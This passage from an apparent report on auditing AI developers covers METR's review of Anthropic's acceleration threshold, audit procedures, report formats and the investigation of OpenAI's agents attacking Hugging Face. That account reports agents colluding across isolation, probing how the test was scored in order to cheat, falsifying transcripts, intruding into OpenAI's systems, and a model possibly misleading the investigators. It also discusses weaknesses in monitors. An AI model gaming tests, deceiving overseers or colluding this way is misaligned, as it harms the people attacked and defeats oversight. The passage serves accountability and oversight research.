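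The number matters because Anthropic has a threshold there. According to Cotra, the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, applies the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

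Anthropic changed its position within days. In early November, it wrote in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This does not resolve METR's point about July. Anthropic may have changed its position because of METR's work, new results from its own models or its lawyers' advice, and outsiders can't tell which.

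METR's review appeared sixteen weeks after 15 July. A company progressing at twice its old pace makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 32 weeks. A review this slow can still be used to correct the record, but by the time people can read its warnings about the models it covers, the company has moved on to better ones.

### A procedure for auditing research

METR estimated a rate of progress and reviewed Anthropic's claims about it. It did not set out to audit how the company approves and supervises its research. A full audit could include both:

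| What the auditor examines | What it can reveal | What METR did at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of models and large training runs | Models that staff use but the company has never announced | Used test scores and internal release dates for unreleased models |
| Computing records | Unlisted runs, or less safety work than promised | Saw figures on training compute, but not the split between capabilities and safety |
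| Plans, approvals and logs | Experiments that began without permission or went further than planned | Not part of its question |
| Interviews with staff | Differences between written rules and practice | About fifteen interviews |
| Monitoring and other controls | Whether the company would notice a model misbehaving | Not part of its question |
| Public and private statements | Claims that are true but misleading | Compared both versions of the August risk report |

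The auditor begins with the company's list of models, because the rest of the audit depends on it. For each model, the company states when training started, how much computing power it used, what the model can access, and when most employees could first use it. Brinsa considers that last date one of the most useful in METR's assessment, because it puts models the company never released on the same timeline as those it did. The auditor then looks for models missing from the list. An unfamiliar model name in an internal chat tool would be an obvious clue, and gaps in the computing records would be another.

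Next, the auditor chooses experiments to examine closely. A sensible selection is all the largest ones, all those in which a model had access to the internet or the company's code, and a random sample of the rest. For each experiment, the auditor compares the approval date with the start date, and the plan with the logs of what the model did. If researchers planned to let a model edit test files and the logs show it editing the company's main code, the auditor asks who noticed and what they did.

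Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, but only if the auditor speaks to the right people. Suppose 2% of employees know about a training run that the company left off its list. An auditor who interviews 15 employees at random has a 74% chance of missing all of them (0.98^15 ≈ 0.74). The auditor would do better to choose people by role, such as the staff who allocate computing power, and to ask several of them separately about the same decision. The company should not select the interviewees, and no manager should be present at the interviews.

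Staff surveys can reach many more people, and an auditor can improve them by addressing METR's criticisms of the February survey. The questions should include options for partial acceleration, such as "about 1.5 times as fast", as well as yes or no. The company should report how many people did not answer. The auditor could also time the same staff on a small task with and without AI help, to see how far their impressions can be trusted.

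The auditor should test the company's controls directly. METR and Redwood Research did this in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, which Bot Mutiny also describes. They found weaknesses in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal AI agents up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. An auditor would normally return with new tests to check the fixes.

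Finally, the auditor compares the company's public statements with its private ones and checks whether someone who read only the public version would reach the same conclusion about an important threshold as someone who read both. Anthropic's August statement would fail that test even though nothing in it was false. The auditor can make this comparison even when most of the evidence is secret, because a finding that the public version misled readers does not reveal what the private version contained.

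### Objections to inspecting research

Companies worry that auditors will fail to protect their secrets. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two security incidents at the evaluator earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

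The objection is serious, because an evaluator that kept several developers' research secrets would be an attractive target for theft. But it is mainly a reason to keep the records on the developer's premises and let evaluators take away only their notes and conclusions.

Another objection is that audits slow down research. METR's assessment probably did not slow Anthropic much, since fifteen interviews and some help with data take little of a large company's time. Requiring approval in advance could slow research far more. If a team runs 200 small experiments a month and waits two days for each approval, it may stop trying unusual ideas. A company can avoid most of this delay by requiring approval only for large training runs and for experiments that give a model new powers, and letting an auditor check a sample of the others afterwards. A delay of several days seems reasonable for the few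 experiments that could do serious damage.

University researchers may object that review threatens academic freedom. A panel could reject a project because its conclusions might embarrass someone, or because the panel dislikes the field. Reviewers can also mistake safety research for dangerous research. A cautious committee might have refused Anthropic's experiment that deliberately trained models to commit sabotage. The Stanford process lowers this risk by having fellow academics discuss changes with the researchers, but funding still depends on completing the review. Panels should therefore have to give written reasons, and researchers should be able to appeal. The objection is much weaker inside companies, where managers already decide which projects to allow.

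The hardest objection to answer is that research audits have no agreed standard to check against. Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature given the state of the science. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Cotra also argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine.

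Anthropic's threshold illustrates the difficulty even though it contains a number. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. METR also compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. An auditor who chose a faster earlier period would calculate a smaller acceleration from the same scores. Since the policy also counts what the company expects, Anthropic could meet the threshold before any measurement showed it, as it now says it has.

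A more precise threshold would specify the index, the earlier period, the method of fitting the trend, and what the company must do when the interval includes two. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole interval lies below it. Auditors can already check whether the list of models is complete, whether someone approved an experiment before it began, and whether the company told the public the same thing it told METR.

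## Reporting the findings and acting on them

Most people who rely on an audit read only the published report, or a sentence quoted from it in a press release, so the auditor has to make clear what the audit did and did not establish.

### What a usable report contains

Brundage and colleagues want every report on a frontier developer to set out the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and recommendations for fixing any problems. Readers also need to know the criteria, the auditor's assumptions and what the company removed. For the imaginary developer that promised to test its models for cyberattack risk, the main entries might be:

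| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The four models released from January to June 2027; cyberattack risk only; in-house models left out because the developer would not include them |
| Criteria | The testing and approval rules in the developer's own safety framework, January 2027 edition |
| Assurance level | AAL-1 |
| Conclusion | The developer tested and approved all four models as promised |
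| Reasons | The auditor read every test log, interviewed six testers and reran three tests with similar results |
| Assumptions | The logs are genuine, and the tested models are the released ones |
| Material withheld | Two pages on how the filters work; the auditor's conclusion does not depend on them |
| Who saw the full version | The board, the head of safety and the state regulator |

Brundage and colleagues propose that the full report go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a standardised summary. If the company writes the summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair, because the company could otherwise leave out the worst findings. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions.

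The company should also have a chance to correct factual errors in a draft. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to record the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final report. Readers could then see whether the auditor changed a finding because of new evidence or only because the company complained.

### Clean, qualified and no conclusion

The auditor of the imaginary developer might reach any of these conclusions:

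- **Clean:** "In our opinion, the developer tested and approved all four models before release, as its safety framework requires."
- **Qualified:** "In our opinion, the developer tested and approved all four models as its framework requires, except that the head of safety approved one of them three days after release."
- **No conclusion:** "The developer could not recover the test logs for two of the four models, so we express no conclusion on whether it followed its framework."

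A reader may infer from the clean conclusion that the developer probably kept its promise, with as much confidence as AAL-1 allows. That conclusion does not justify inferring that the models are safe, or inferring anything about the in-house models.

The qualified conclusion is nearly as reassuring about everything except the late approval. Readers have to decide for themselves how much the exception matters. Three days without a signature may be trivial if the tests had already gone well, but not if the head of safety was still waiting for the results. A good report would explain which it was. If the auditor found failures throughout the work, "except" would be misleading, and the auditor should conclude that the developer did not follow its framework. (Auditors of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act use different labels for a similar range of opinions.)

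When the auditor reaches no conclusion, the developer has neither passed nor failed. The reader still learns that the developer keeps poor records, and should be suspicious if it later announces that "auditors found no problems". If the developer had the logs but withheld them without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion instead.

### When a finding expires

If the developer updates its assistant every six weeks, by the end of the year people will be using a model four updates newer than the June version covered in the report. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way people get access. If one of these changes materially, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviews it. A fixed expiry date for each finding would account for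 gradual changes that nobody reports. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. However, AI developers change their products far more often than airlines do, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be before it counts.

How often auditors should review something depends on how quickly it changes. Governance, security and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. Engineers can switch off a filter in an afternoon, so a yearly audit is a poor way to check one. Auditors should also do a review whenever there is a release, a large training run or a serious incident. The law or the contract should list these triggers in advance, because a company that decides for itself what counts as an incident can avoid the review, much as New York employers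 could decide that the hiring law did not cover them.

For settings and behaviour that change daily, Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring. The monitor has to tolerate some failures, or it will constantly raise false alarms. Suppose the file assistant normally deletes something without approval in 0.1% of tasks, and a monitor checks 2,000 random tasks a day, finding two failures on average. If it raises an alarm at six or more, chance alone would set it off on about 1.7% of days, or six times a year. If an update raised the failure rate to 0.5%, the monitor would have a 93% chance of catching it on the first day. The yearly audit is still needed alongside monitoring, because a monitor would miss a new kind of failure that nobody had set it up to count, or a safety team that had lost its influence over releases.

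### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed example of a triggered review followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident but limited the dates they could cover, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, 44 days after the last day they examined.

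The three investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they collaborated, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

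The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which led them to look for other ways to pass. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, apparently as experiments.

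The investigators almost missed the falsified transcripts, which came to light only on their third visit. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected. On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of these to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that its selection covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited them back for the third visit and supplied a much fuller set, and they found the likely author of 99 messages in a new sample of 100. An auditor should always run a check like this on evidence the company has selected.

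OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the missing transcripts, but the investigation had several other limits. The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and describing one deceptive act too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately, but they could not have done the work in the time they had without it.

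The agreed scope also left out some of the questions that matter most to the public. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own computers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for a fuller inquiry that would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the planned repairs would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations to establish the basic facts sooner. Doing both makes sense, as long as the company cannot stop after the narrower investigation.

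Wijk and colleagues also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their main conclusions. A legal duty to let investigators in after a serious incident would remove much of this pressure.

### Whether audits change products

The best-known evidence that an audit can change companies' behaviour is several years old and concerns much simpler AI. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries to test three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

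Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. The table gives the share of darker-skinned women whom each program misclassified:

| Company | In the first audit? | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
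| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. They could not have trained their programs on the test photographs, because the researchers had not yet shared them. Error fell overall as well as for darker-skinned women, so the companies had not improved results for that group by making them worse for everyone else.

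The comparison with Kairos and Amazon has two weaknesses. Nobody had tested either company in 2017, so they may also have improved, and the researchers did not choose at random which companies to name. Still, the named companies improved so much and so quickly that the audit probably contributed substantially. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions.

The repairs addressed only part of the problem. The US standards agency NIST later tested 189 programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM's attempt to diversify its data also risked a new harm, because it used photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

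Companies can also make a repair look better than it is. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

### What turns a finding into a repair

Publicity pushed the face-analysis companies to improve partly because the researchers named several competitors at once, and none wanted to be the last to improve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* lost much of this pressure because it made the developers hard to compare, though they might not have taken part otherwise. Publicity also works best when outsiders can repeat the test, because a company can wait for the news coverage to pass if the evidence is secret.

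Private recommendations can work too, particularly before a release. In 2025, OpenAI was about to release gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone could download. It asked METR to review its experiments on whether criminals could retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of those six. For example, OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected version of a biology test that had been overstating their scores.

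OpenAI only partly met one urgent recommendation, which was to set clear criteria for calling a model highly capable of causing harm. It replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. It may have had good reasons, but sharing the thresholds would have made it easier for outsiders to object to a later release. The adoption rate is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI would make larger changes, because it accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.

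A regulator can insist on the expensive ones, and should set a deadline and have someone check the result. Insurers could add pressure by charging more to cover businesses that use unaudited models. Some insurers now exclude harm from AI altogether, while others sell special policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly what ordinary policies may exclude. They also propose that governments buy AI for sensitive work, such as health and defence, only from audited developers. However, buyers have little influence over a company that sells nothing. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products. Regulation is probably the only one of these pressures that would work on such companies.

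### Credit the company has not earned

A company can benefit from an audit without fixing anything. If the imaginary developer gets a clean conclusion about its cyberattack tests, it may advertise that independent experts have "audited our AI for safety". The claim has some basis, but customers will assume the auditors examined much more than they did.

Limited reviews of real companies carry the same risk. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this approval right did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of OpenAI's paper. METR disclosed all of this, but a reader told only that outside experts reviewed the model would not know it.

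The Hugging Face investigation drew a similar complaint. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms for access" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The complaint is fair about OpenAI's control of the scope and redactions, but the reader undervalues the extra transcripts OpenAI provided when the investigators asked.

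Auditors can prevent some of this with contracts that require the company to state the audit's scope and date whenever it mentions the conclusion, and that allow the auditor to correct misleading claims in public. The imaginary developer would then have to make the accurate but less impressive claim that an auditor had checked its cyberattack testing for four models in the first half of 2027.
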